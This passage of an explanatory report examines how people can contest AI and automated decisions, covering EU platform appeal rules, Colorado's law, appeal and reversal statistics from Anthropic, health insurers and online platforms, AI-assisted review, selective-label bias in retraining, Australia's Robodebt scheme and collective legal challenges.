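Enforcement may also start slowly. Staney reports that a court order has put it on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge to the law by xAI, the developer of Grok. The attorney general's office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organizations adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding, and asks for at least twelve months to comply. But the same promise could leave an applicant without a remedy if her lender carelessly ignores her request, because she can't sue over it and the state may not act.

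### Decisions about online content

The EU's Digital Services Act provides a detailed procedure for disputes with online platforms. If a social network removes a post or suspends an account, Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff have to supervise the process. These rules apply even if a person made the original decision, so the user doesn't have to show that it was fully automated.

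If the complaint fails, the user can take it to an independent dispute body under Article 21. The body should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 for very complex cases, but the platform doesn't have to follow its decision. The user pays little or nothing. Small platforms are mostly exempt from both articles.

People who report a post can use the same procedure if the platform refuses to remove it. If someone posted the false fraud story about the schoolteacher on a large social network, she could report it, complain to the platform if it refused, and then go to a dispute body. These articles apply to services that spread users' content to the public, so they generally don't cover a chatbot that writes the same story in a private answer.

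### Why most chatbot answers fall outside these laws

Laws on automated decisions protect people when an organization decides something about them. If an airline's chatbot gives a customer the wrong fare rule, it has provided information rather than made a decision, and an employee may be the one who later refuses to pay. The customer can rely on ordinary law, such as the rules on misleading statements, but has no right under Article 22 to have a person reconsider the chatbot's answer.

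If a school dismissed the teacher because a chatbot said she was a convicted fraudster, she could try to extend the SCHUFA judgment to the chatbot's developer. She could argue that the chatbot's statement determined the school's decision, as SCHUFA's score determined the lender's. But SCHUFA sells its scores to lenders for use in such decisions, while the developer may not know that the school exists. She would have a stronger claim against the school. If a parent read the story and avoided her, that wouldn't be a decision of the kind these laws cover, so she would have to rely on rectification or defamation.

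Colorado's law explicitly exempts general chatbots that answer consumers' questions if nobody markets, configures or intends them for important decisions and their usage policies prohibit such use. The exemption would probably not cover a landlord who used a general chatbot to rank tenants, because the landlord would intend it for an important decision. The law also excludes search and content moderation.

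Colorado has a separate law for chatbots, but it addresses other dangers. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, its main requirements are that operators estimate users' ages, disclose that users are talking to an AI, protect minors from sexual content and emotional dependence, and have a protocol for users at risk of suicide. The August draft of the rules defined a complaint about a chatbot only as a report that its content or behaviour broke the operator's own policies or the chatbot law, so a report of a wrong answer about a fare may not qualify.

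## How appeals work in practice

Laws give some people a right to a review, but the organization that made the decision usually designs the review. It chooses how to notify people, what evidence to keep, who hears the appeal and whether a reversal changes the model. Published figures show that few people appeal and success rates range from a few percent to over 90 percent.

### From notice to decision

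Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the Centre handles an appeal from start to finish. The Centre is one of the independent bodies that hear disputes with social media platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). A user can submit a short form for free within six months of a suspension. Staff check that they can hear the case, then ask the platform for the content behind its decision. For a suspended account, this is the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Staff then decide whether the platform followed its own policies and tell both sides the result. The process takes 65 days on average.

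Many disputes never become formal appeals. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Myers West about platforms that removed users' content. The 230 users who appealed had difficulties with the process. Of another 245 who didn't appeal, some didn't know how and others expected no response.

Users banned from Anthropic's chatbot Claude must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, so people who have lost access to their login can't use it. Anthropic's Safeguards team handles the appeals, and the company warns that replies are taking longer than usual.

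The reviewer then needs a record of what happened. Platforms often tell Appeals Centre Europe that they can't find the post, or send something of little use, such as the user's profile text. If a platform doesn't provide the content within 30 days, the Centre can decide in the user's favor by default, which stops the platform from winning by withholding evidence. But the Centre's decisions aren't binding, so the platform can keep the user suspended even after a default decision.

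The outcome of an appeal depends as much on what the reviewer can check as on who the reviewer is. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026), two of whom work for Amazon, studied appeals by sellers whom an online marketplace had blocked. After a first reviewer rejected an appeal, a second reviewer looked at it again. The second reviewers often reversed a rejection because they had checked more, for example by confirming an invoice with a supplier, rather than because they had reasoned better about the same documents. Cases that ended in reversal involved 144 percent more checks on average than cases that didn't.

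### Review by a model

The easiest way to review a decision is to run the same model again. If nothing in the file has changed, the model will probably repeat its answer, so a rerun is useful mainly when the person has corrected an error or added a fact the model can use. People may also distrust a rerun. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites research on procedural justice in which people thought an appeal was less fair if the original decision-maker heard it.

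If a different model reviews the appeal, it can catch mistakes that only the first model makes, but not those they share. LLM judges also tend to favour polished writing over substance, which could hurt an appellant who has good evidence but writes clumsily.

Du and colleagues built the best-documented example, a system that uses Claude Sonnet 4 to review rejected sellers' appeals. It finds similar past cases, identifies the checks that settled them, and looks for evidence in the new file that would satisfy those checks. If a crucial document is missing, the system requests it instead of guessing. In tests on past cases, its decisions matched those of the human second reviewers 95.8 percent of the time. The language model alone matched them 70.8 percent of the time, and 63 percent when similar cases were simply pasted into its prompt. These tests probably involved only about 25 cases.

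The marketplace began using the system on live appeals in January 2026. In the first 136 cases, it matched the human reviewer's decision 132 times and never approved a seller whom the human kept blocked. Du and colleagues attribute the four mismatches to checks that only people could do, such as inspecting stock in a warehouse. That explanation fits three of them, where the system asked for more information and the human rejected the appeal. But their figures imply that in the fourth, the system would have rejected a seller whom the human reinstated, which is the error an appeal is supposed to prevent.

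Agreement between the system and human reviewers doesn't prove that either was right. The system reviewed decisions by people who had written down their reasons, so it might do worse on an automated ban that came with only a score.

### Humans only on appeal

Cohen, Babic and colleagues propose in *How AI can learn from the law* (2023) that AI make the first decision and a human get involved only if someone appeals. They argue that this saves experts' time and lets people raise facts that a model leaves out. For example, an algorithm that allocates kidneys may reasonably consider the distance between donor and recipient, but a human could make an exception for a patient in Hawaii, where organs always travel a long way.

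Some argue that having people check every decision can make the results worse. Suppose a model refuses 10,000 applicants, 500 of them wrongly, and human reviewers check every refusal. If they reverse 80 percent of the wrong refusals but also 5 percent of the correct ones, they fix 400 errors and introduce 475, so the total rises from 500 to 575.

| | Wrong refusals reversed | Correct refusals reversed | Errors left |
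|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Humans review all 10,000 | 400 | 475 | 575 |
| Humans review appeals from 250 wrongly and 300 correctly refused applicants | 200 | 15 | 315 |
| Humans review appeals from 50 wrongly and 300 correctly refused applicants | 40 | 15 | 475 |

Reviewing only appeals works better here because mistakes are much more common among appealed decisions. But the advantage mostly disappears if just one in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes a related objection, that a right to ask for human review puts the burden on people after a decision has already harmed them.

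Cohen and colleagues borrow several designs from the courts. A reviewer could decide some questions from scratch and overturn the original decision on others only for a clear error. A specialized team could hear all appeals about one model and consider similar cases together. That might expose a bias that no single case reveals, such as that of a hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs because it used past spending to estimate them. To limit the number of appeals, an organization could charge a fee or choose which ones to hear, though Cohen and colleagues suggest free assistants for people who would struggle to appeal. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing these designs.

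### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, people are bad at judging the quality of algorithmic decisions and typically make things worse when they override them. If so, the reviewers in the example above may be more accurate than real ones.

Seeing a wrong AI assessment first can skew a person's judgment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in which participants judged legal cases from testimonies, either before or after seeing an AI system's assessment. When the AI was wrong, those who judged first stayed closer to what the testimonies indicated. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first seemed to help in the first experiment, but there was no significant benefit in the second, larger one.

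An organization could hide the model's score from the reviewer of an appeal until the reviewer has reached a view. It can't fully hide the outcome, because people appeal only decisions that went against them. Mixing in some cases that nobody appealed would help, since the reviewer could no longer assume that the model's decision was unfavorable.

People don't always defer to a model. In an experiment by Lee, Alvero and colleagues, admissions officers made much the same decisions whichever of two scores they saw. But those officers were making first decisions and had the full application, whereas a reviewer with a queue of appeals may see little beyond the model's output.

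AI can also help reviewers find evidence. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a tool for US courts, which have to check millions of default judgments a year. These are judgments against people who never responded to a lawsuit. The tool compares each case with the legal requirements and cites the relevant documents. In a controlled study with 66 law students, it reduced errors by up to 62 percent and review time by up to 34 percent. It helped most with requirements that involved searching through many documents.

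The students weren't reviewing an AI's decisions, and they had more time than court staff. Still, the result suggests that a rule like Colorado's, which bars AI from assisting in a review, could make reviews somewhat less accurate. A tool that points to documents is easier to check than one that recommends a verdict, though this tool did both.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic (2026) publishes half-yearly numbers of account bans, appeals and reversals. The two percentages in the table are calculated from its rounded figures.

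| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

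Bans and appeals at Anthropic both rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate as it banned more people. But its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or more of the wrongly banned users may have appealed.

The mix of bans may have changed too. Anthropic bans people for repeatedly violating its usage policy, for creating an account in a country it doesn't serve and for breaking its terms of service. The text published with the figures for late 2025 mentioned the usage policy and the terms of service (Anthropic, 2026). Six months later, the accompanying text also mentioned the policy on supported regions, so the two totals may not cover the same kinds of ban. A mistake about someone's location is probably easier to prove than a mistake about what they meant by a prompt.

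Some of the reversals in early 2026 may also come from appeals filed in 2025. But people filed only 52,000 appeals in the previous half-year, so such reversals can't explain much of the increase unless Anthropic reversed a very large share of its backlog.

The figures don't show which bans were automated or how much of each appeal review a person carries out. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company detects violations with classifiers, which are versions of Claude with special prompts or training. A classifier may flag an account for a person to decide on, or its result may lead directly to a ban.

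### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

It is tempting to conclude that 10.6 percent of Anthropic's bans were wrong. But people choose whether to appeal, and those who were wrongly banned may be more likely to do so. If e is the share of all bans that are wrong, and reviewers always decide correctly, the reversal rate is

$$R = \frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_r}$$

where a_w is the share of wrongly banned people who appeal and a_r is the share of rightly banned people who appeal. R equals e only if the two groups appeal at the same rate (or if every ban is right or every ban is wrong).

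With 42,000 reversals among 11.4 million bans, the same figures fit very different error rates:

| Share of wrongly banned people who appeal | Number of wrongful bans | Share of all bans that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5%, the same as everyone else | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

Someone who has broken no rule has more reason to appeal than a spammer with hundreds of accounts, which suggests an error rate below 10.6 percent. But a wrongly banned casual user might switch to another chatbot instead of appealing. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they rejected half of the valid appeals and never reversed a correct ban, every figure in the last two columns would double.

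Reviewing a random sample would give a much better estimate of the error rate. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests estimating a system's error rates by reviewing a set of cases more intensively. If Anthropic carefully reviewed 1,000 random bans and found 37 mistakes, it could estimate the error rate at roughly 2.5 to 4.9 percent, regardless of how many people had appealed.

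### Health-insurance denials

US health insurers have to publish more about their denials. Some decisions involve AI, but the statistics don't separate these from decisions by people or by simpler software. They still show how rarely people appeal, even when the decision concerns their medical care.

The table combines three analyses by KFF, a health-policy research organization: *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) and *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Medicare Advantage plans are private plans mainly for older people, Medicaid plans are for people on low incomes, and people buy Marketplace plans for themselves. Prior authorization is approval that a patient needs before treatment, and a claim is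 a request for the insurer to pay afterwards.

| Denials | Year | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, at least in part |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorization | 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| Marketplace, prior authorization | 2025 | Not reported | 43% |
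| Marketplace, in-network claims | 2024 | 0.3% | 34% |

The 2025 figures cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so the drop from 80.7 to 67 percent may not be a real decline. The 34 percent success rate comes from KFF's statement that insurers upheld 66 percent of appealed denials. KFF's totals, 165,863 upheld out of 262,982, give a rate of 37 percent.

Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 4.1 million requests in 2024. About 470,000 of those denials were appealed, and about 380,000 of the appeals succeeded. If one in ten of the other 3.6 million denials was also wrong, about 360,000 mistakes went unchallenged, nearly as many as were reversed on appeal.

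A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence available, because the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it later. Rules also affect how often appeals succeed. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may encourage insurers to consider the first appeal more carefully. The other two kinds of plan have no automatic outside review.

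Few patients seek outside review themselves. In Marketplace plans, people did so for about 4 percent of the denials that insurers had upheld on appeal. A 2023 KFF survey found that only 40 percent of consumers thought they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

Success rates also varied widely between insurers. In Medicare Advantage, Centene reversed more than 90 percent of appealed denials, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40 percent. Centene may make more mistakes in its initial decisions or be more willing to correct them, and patients can't tell which from these percentages.

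### Appeals against online platforms

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems and that platforms reversed 30 percent of them.

Reversal rates vary widely between platforms. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an independent analysis of platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025, gives an overall rate of 39.1 percent across 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 93.5 percent at the online shop SHEIN, 46.2 percent at TikTok and 9.6 percent at YouTube. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. YouTube's low rate could reflect accurate decisions, strict reviewers or many hopeless complaints. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly filing clearly unfounded complaints,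 though some of the suspended users may have had valid complaints.

Users took only 14,989 disputes to out-of-court bodies in those six months. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5 percent went against the platform. Many users win because the platform sends no evidence, so this figure may overstate how often platforms wrongly reject complaints.

In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe issued 7,378 default decisions for users without seeing the content. When it could examine the content, it overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193. Users therefore won 88 percent of all cases, but 59 percent of those in which the Centre could examine the content. Even the 59 percent may be unrepresentative, because it covers only cases for which platforms supplied evidence.

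Account suspensions are the closest parallel to Anthropic's bans. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150. It overturned 35 percent of the suspensions in those cases. The other users could at best get a default decision, made without assessing whether the suspension was justified.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded cases. Where User Rights had expected the platform to supply the restricted content under dispute, information was missing in 66 percent of its decisions. TikTok ended up following its recommendation in about 90 percent of all TikTok cases, and Meta did so in about 13 percent of all Meta cases. Eder and Russo work for User Rights,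 and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so both organizations stand to gain if platforms take the system seriously.

### What people value in an appeal

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices each between pairs of hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and whether it offered features such as an appeal to a human. Because these varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one changed the chance that someone chose a system.

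| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision, not AI alone | 27.2 points |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 points |

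Job seekers valued an appeal about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30 percent. If they valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, an appeal should have mattered more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues think people may value the procedure partly for its own sake. But the job seekers weren't told how often appeals succeeded, so some may have assumed that an error-prone employer would also handle appeals badly. They were also choosing between imaginary systems, not reacting to a real rejection.

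Yurrita Semperena (2025) studied perceptions of fairness in a crowdsourced experiment about a loan decision, described in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*. Explanations and a chance to appeal made people see the process as fairer. Human oversight had no clear effect in this experiment, although a later study in the same dissertation found that human intervention helped.

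Feeling fairly treated is a poor test of whether an appeal works. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Lind and colleagues in which people thought a procedure was fairer if they could give their views, even when it was too late to change the decision. An organization could therefore make people feel better about its decisions by offering an appeal that almost never succeeds.

### Retraining a model on appealed cases

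A reversal can help other people if the organization uses it to improve the model. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that this is an advantage of AI in public administration. When an appeal corrects one official among thousands, the others carry on as before, and that official may repeat the mistake. An agency can test a central AI system and correct it for everyone.

But appealed cases are a poor training set on their own. Suppose a company offers its appeal form only in English. It bans 10,000 English speakers and 10,000 other users, and 1,000 of the bans in each group are wrong. Wrongly banned English speakers appeal 40 percent of the time, and other wrongly banned users 4 percent. In both groups, 2 percent of the rightly banned users appeal. (All these figures are invented.)

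| | English speakers | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals from wrongly banned users | 400 | 40 |
| Appeals from rightly banned users | 180 | 180 |
| Share of appealed bans that were wrong | 69% | 18% |
| Share of all bans that were wrong | 10% | 10% |

Even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly, a model trained only on these cases learns that bans on English speakers are usually mistakes and bans on other users usually aren't. It will probably become more lenient towards English speakers, including those who break the rules. Other users suffer just as many wrongful bans but benefit much less from the retraining. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* raises a similar concern, that wealthier students would be more likely to appeal unfairly low exam grades.

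This is a form of the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of a university that learns how well students do only if it admits them. A common correction weights each known case by one divided by its probability of being in the data. Here, each successful appeal from an English speaker would count as 1/0.40 = 2.5 wrongful bans, and each one from another user as 1/0.04 = 25. That gives the correct total of 1,000 for each group.

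However, small probabilities make the estimate unstable. If 30 or 50 of the other users happened to win appeals instead of 40, the estimate would be 750 or 1,250. The company also needs to know how likely wrongly banned people are to appeal, and it can't learn that from appeals alone.

Weighting can't correct for cases that have no chance of entering the data. People don't appeal when a company fails to ban them, so appeals contain no examples of rule-breakers whom the model missed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that standard corrections for a biased sample often can't solve this selective labels problem, and proposes adding training data based on decisions that experts make consistently. This could fill some gaps, but the model would also learn any mistake the experts consistently make.

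A company could instead add a random sample of accounts to the training data, including banned users who didn't appeal and users it never banned. In the example, reviewing 1,000 random bans from each group would uncover about 100 wrongful bans per group, compared with 400 and 40 among the appeals. The company could then reinstate the wrongly banned users in the sample, including those who couldn't read the form.

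## Whether feedback channels give people a remedy

A company that trains its chatbot on complaints may make fewer mistakes next year. But the airline customer who complained may still be out of pocket, and the schoolteacher may never have had a way to complain. This suggests an argument that feedback doesn't give people a remedy:

1. A person has a remedy only if someone with the power to change the output reconsiders it and someone repairs the harm.
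2. Training on feedback changes future outputs. The developer decides whether to do it and owes the person who complained no answer.
3. Many people whom an output affects aren't users, so they can't give feedback.
4. Therefore, feedback alone doesn't give people a remedy.

The first two premises are enough to support the conclusion for users. Given the third, feedback would not help people like the teacher even if it gave users a remedy.

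### Does a remedy need a second look?

People can sometimes get a remedy without having an individual answer reconsidered. If an airline noticed its chatbot's mistake about a fare, it could refund every customer who had asked about that fare, without waiting for a complaint. People need an answer reconsidered mainly when the organization denies that it made a mistake. A remedy requires repairing the harm, and people also need a way to obtain that repair from an organization that disagrees with them. Training a model on feedback doesn't repair the harm or give people a way to obtain repair.

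If a company promised to investigate every written objection and compensate everyone it had misled, it would be running a complaints procedure. People would get their remedy from that procedure, not from the training. A critic might say this makes the claim that feedback gives no remedy true by definition, since it defines feedback as a signal that nobody has to answer.

### Preventing errors and repairing them

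Preventing many errors may do more good than reversing a few. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people this year and can afford only one of two changes. Hearing appeals would reverse 100 of those refusals, while using complaints to improve the model would prevent 400 wrong refusals next year. If only the number of errors matters, the lender should improve the model.

This is a good reason to collect feedback, but it would not change the decisions for the 1,000 people refused this year. A hospital that learns from a botched operation still owes something to the patient. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) similarly give a company's grievance procedure two functions, which are to find systemic problems by looking for patterns in complaints and to repair harm early. Training on feedback can serve only the first of these functions.

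The lender may not have to choose, either, since the cases it checks on appeal can also help to improve the model.

### When a better answer is enough

The person who complains sometimes benefits. A chatbot can correct its answer at once, and a model that adapts to each user can avoid repeating the mistake. If someone asks for a vegan recipe, gets one with bacon and objects before going shopping, a new recipe repairs all the harm. In such cases the second premise is false, and an appeal procedure would be pointless.

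A chatbot that adapts to a correction doesn't repair the harm if someone has already acted on the wrong answer. Remembering the correct fare rule for a customer's next trip, for example, doesn't refund the last one. Adaptation also doesn't help when the harm comes from what other people read. It therefore isn't a remedy for harm that outlasts the conversation or affects someone outside it, which includes most of the serious cases.

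### Would cheap AI review solve the problem?

AI could let companies hear many more appeals. A system like the one Du and colleagues tested on blocked sellers could grant the clearest appeals immediately and pass the rest to people, so that only a person could reject an appeal.

The amount of work this saves depends on how many appeals are valid. Suppose 100,000 people appeal, and the system recognizes 80 percent of the valid appeals and grants no others. If 80,000 are valid, it grants 64,000 and leaves 36,000 for human reviewers. If 10,000 are valid, it grants 8,000 and leaves 92,000. A company that receives mostly invalid appeals would therefore save little work unless it also let the system reject appeals.

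Lowering the cost of review also doesn't help people who have no decision they can appeal. The teacher first needs the right to bring a challenge.

Formal appeals have their own problems. Only about 3.5 percent of Anthropic's account bans in early 2026 led to an appeal, and a 2020 United Nations report found that few non-state grievance procedures work as intended. Adding an appeal form may therefore not achieve much, but that doesn't make feedback a remedy.

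### Six tests for a channel

The UN principles give eight criteria for a good grievance procedure. It should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights, and a source of continuous learning, and the company running it should consult the people it is for. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for short, published deadlines and says that silence from the organization shouldn't count as a refusal. It also says that reviewers should have guaranteed access to the records they need and that the company shouldn't decide which cases they may hear.

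Six tests cover the parts of these lists that matter most to one person with a complaint:

- Notice: does she learn about the output and how to challenge it?
- Standing: may she bring a challenge, even if she isn't a user?
- Reasons: does she get an explanation of the result that she can answer?
- Independent reviewer: does someone other than the organization she is complaining about decide?
- Binding result: does the organization have to act on the outcome?
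- Repair: does she get a reversal, a correction or compensation?

The test of a binding result is stricter than the UN principles, which favour solutions that both sides agree on for procedures that companies run. Under the principles, a company can't legitimately decide complaints against itself on its own, so an independent third party should make any ruling that is needed. An agreement that the company has to honour would also pass the test.

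The table applies the tests to the channels as organizations usually offer them. For structured argument, it uses researchers' designs.

| Channel | Notice | Standing | Reasons | Independent reviewer | Binding result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | User sees the answer | Users | A reply, perhaps not the real reason | No | No | A better answer in that chat |
| Ratings | User sees the answer | Users | No | No | No | No |
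| Written objections used for training | User sees the answer | Users | No | No | No | No |
| Structured argument | If the institution tells people | Whoever the institution admits | Yes, though perhaps not the model's own | Depends on who scores the arguments | If the institution agrees | A new decision |
| Correction request | Often not | The person described, user or not | Varies | A regulator or court, if the company refuses | Often only after a ruling | A corrected or blocked statement |
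| Appeal | Usually | Mostly decision subjects | Varies | Sometimes | Usually, but some outside bodies only recommend | Reversal, seldom compensation |

Written objections are much more useful than ratings for training because they give the developer more detail, but they don't entitle the person who wrote them to any more of a remedy. Seeing an answer also doesn't give a user full notice, because the user may not realize that it is wrong.

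The correction request is the only channel in the table that is clearly open to the teacher, and she can use it only after she finds out about the false story.

### Robodebt

A channel can pass most of these tests for individuals and still leave a harmful system running. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, to spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period and compare the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

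Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. If she couldn't explain the difference, she would owe a debt.

Australia's Robodebt scheme put the burden of proof on the wrong side by making people disprove the debts it claimed they owed. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the operator of a system should have to show that a contested decision is fair and follows the relevant norms. The government had no legal basis for debts that rested only on averaged income. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026),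 it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

People could appeal against Robodebt debts to an independent tribunal. The tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government continued the scheme. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains that the tribunal heard first appeals in private and didn't publish its decisions. The cases would have become public if the government had appealed, and it avoided that by accepting each loss.

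The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, later found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" (The Canberra Times, *Like reading your own obituary*). The official who ran the department's internal reviews told the inquiry she had never read an important 2017 ruling against the scheme (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

A class action got much further. Lawyers filed it on 19 November 2019, and a court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. Two members of the class tried to reopen the settlement, and in June 2026 the court approved a new one worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the first. Up to A$475 million of this is for compensation, A$13.5 million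 for legal costs and A$60 million for running the payment scheme.

People who repaid money can take A$1,750 without evidence, or ask for an individual assessment that may bring them more. People who repaid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them. The fixed A$1,750 payment provides a remedy without anyone having to reconsider each case.

The result also shows the limits of collective action. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered for compensation. That is fewer than a third of the number wrongly billed. After the company that funded the litigation takes A$35 million, an average of at most about A$3,500 remains for each registered person, before interest. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, some twelve years after many of the debts.

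The lawsuit also probably didn't end the scheme by itself, since the judge dates the scheme's end to the month the lawsuit began. Individual appeals did help the people who won them, often years before the class action paid anyone. But each successful appeal cancelled only one person's debt and left the rule in place for everyone else.

### Groups, unions, auditors and courts

An individual has to notice the harm, gather evidence and find time to complain, often over a sum too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A group can share that work and show a pattern that isn't visible in any one person's file.

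Only two of the 43 disputes in Pi and colleagues' case list involved affected individuals acting alone. One was the Air Canada case, and the other was a lawsuit over voice recordings at McDonald's drive-throughs, which ended without a visible result. Each of the others involved a public-interest group, a professional body, a union or a regulator. Lone complainants are surely more common than their share of the list, because groups attract more publicity.

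Unions can challenge a rule before a particular member loses their job because of it. In 2014, the teachers' federation in Houston sued the school district over a secret formula for rating teachers. Three years later, the district agreed not to fire teachers over scores they couldn't challenge.

Auditors can act even earlier, before anyone has a decision to appeal. Missouri published a new formula for deciding who qualified for Medicaid services before using it. Legal aid groups and a formal audit found systematic errors, and the state delayed the change. When it switched to the new formula in October 2024, fewer people lost coverage than early projections had suggested.

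Courts and regulators can force an organization to act only if they can enforce their decisions against it. European authorities fined Clearview AI, a US facial-recognition company, a total of 95.7 million euros for misusing people's data, but the company has largely avoided paying by arguing that European law doesn't apply to it. By contrast, authors who sued Anthropic in the US over pirated books won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion and the destruction of the pirated data sets. Pi and colleagues point out that both disputes had well-documented harm and active coalitions. The main difference was that the US case was before a court with the power to enforce its decision.

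Collective challenges work best when one rule harms many people in the same way. The teacher's problem is harder to challenge collectively, because the chatbot generates a different false story about each person it defames. An organization could bring these people together to show that the stories have a common cause, but each person would still have to prove that the story about them was false.

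### How organizations resist

Pi and colleagues group the ways organizations resisted challenges into six strategies. The table shows how often each appears in their case list, and an organization could use more than one.

| Strategy | Cases out of 43 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defending the system | 20 | After a false face match led to the arrest of a pregnant woman, Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work" |
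| Avoiding scrutiny | 16 | Houston's school district said its formula was a trade secret |
| Denying responsibility | 15 | Workday said it only supplied hiring software and didn't make the decisions |
| Denying or playing down harm | 15 | Cruise's first report on a robotaxi accident left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restricting challenges | 9 | São Paulo argued that facial recognition in its metro was exempt from data-protection law |
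| Conceding a little or delaying | 6 | Amazon appealed a 32-million-euro fine for monitoring workers and continued the practice meanwhile |

Some of these responses may have been justified. The Detroit police may have investigated badly, for example, and a company is entitled to appeal a fine. But even an argument that eventually fails takes the other side time and money to answer, and a large organization can usually spare both more easily.

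Pi and colleagues advise challengers to find out early who built, bought and used a system. If the organization wants to argue about accuracy, they suggest asking instead whether people had a fair chance to object, an approach that worked in the Idaho Medicaid dispute. They also recommend planning for what happens after a victory. Nearly eight years after the Idaho settlement, a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays and appointed an official to oversee the work.

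### Who has to answer

Workday's defence raises a problem for anyone who contests an AI output. Several organizations usually contribute to the output, and each can say another is responsible. Balayn, Pi and colleagues call this the "many hands problem" in *From Stem to Stern* (2024).

The loan applicant sees only the refusal, so she can't know who made the mistake. A data supplier may have recorded debts of 15,000 when she owed 8,000, the developer of the scoring model may have given debt too much weight, or the lender may have set its threshold too high. If the record is wrong, only the supplier can correct it at its source.

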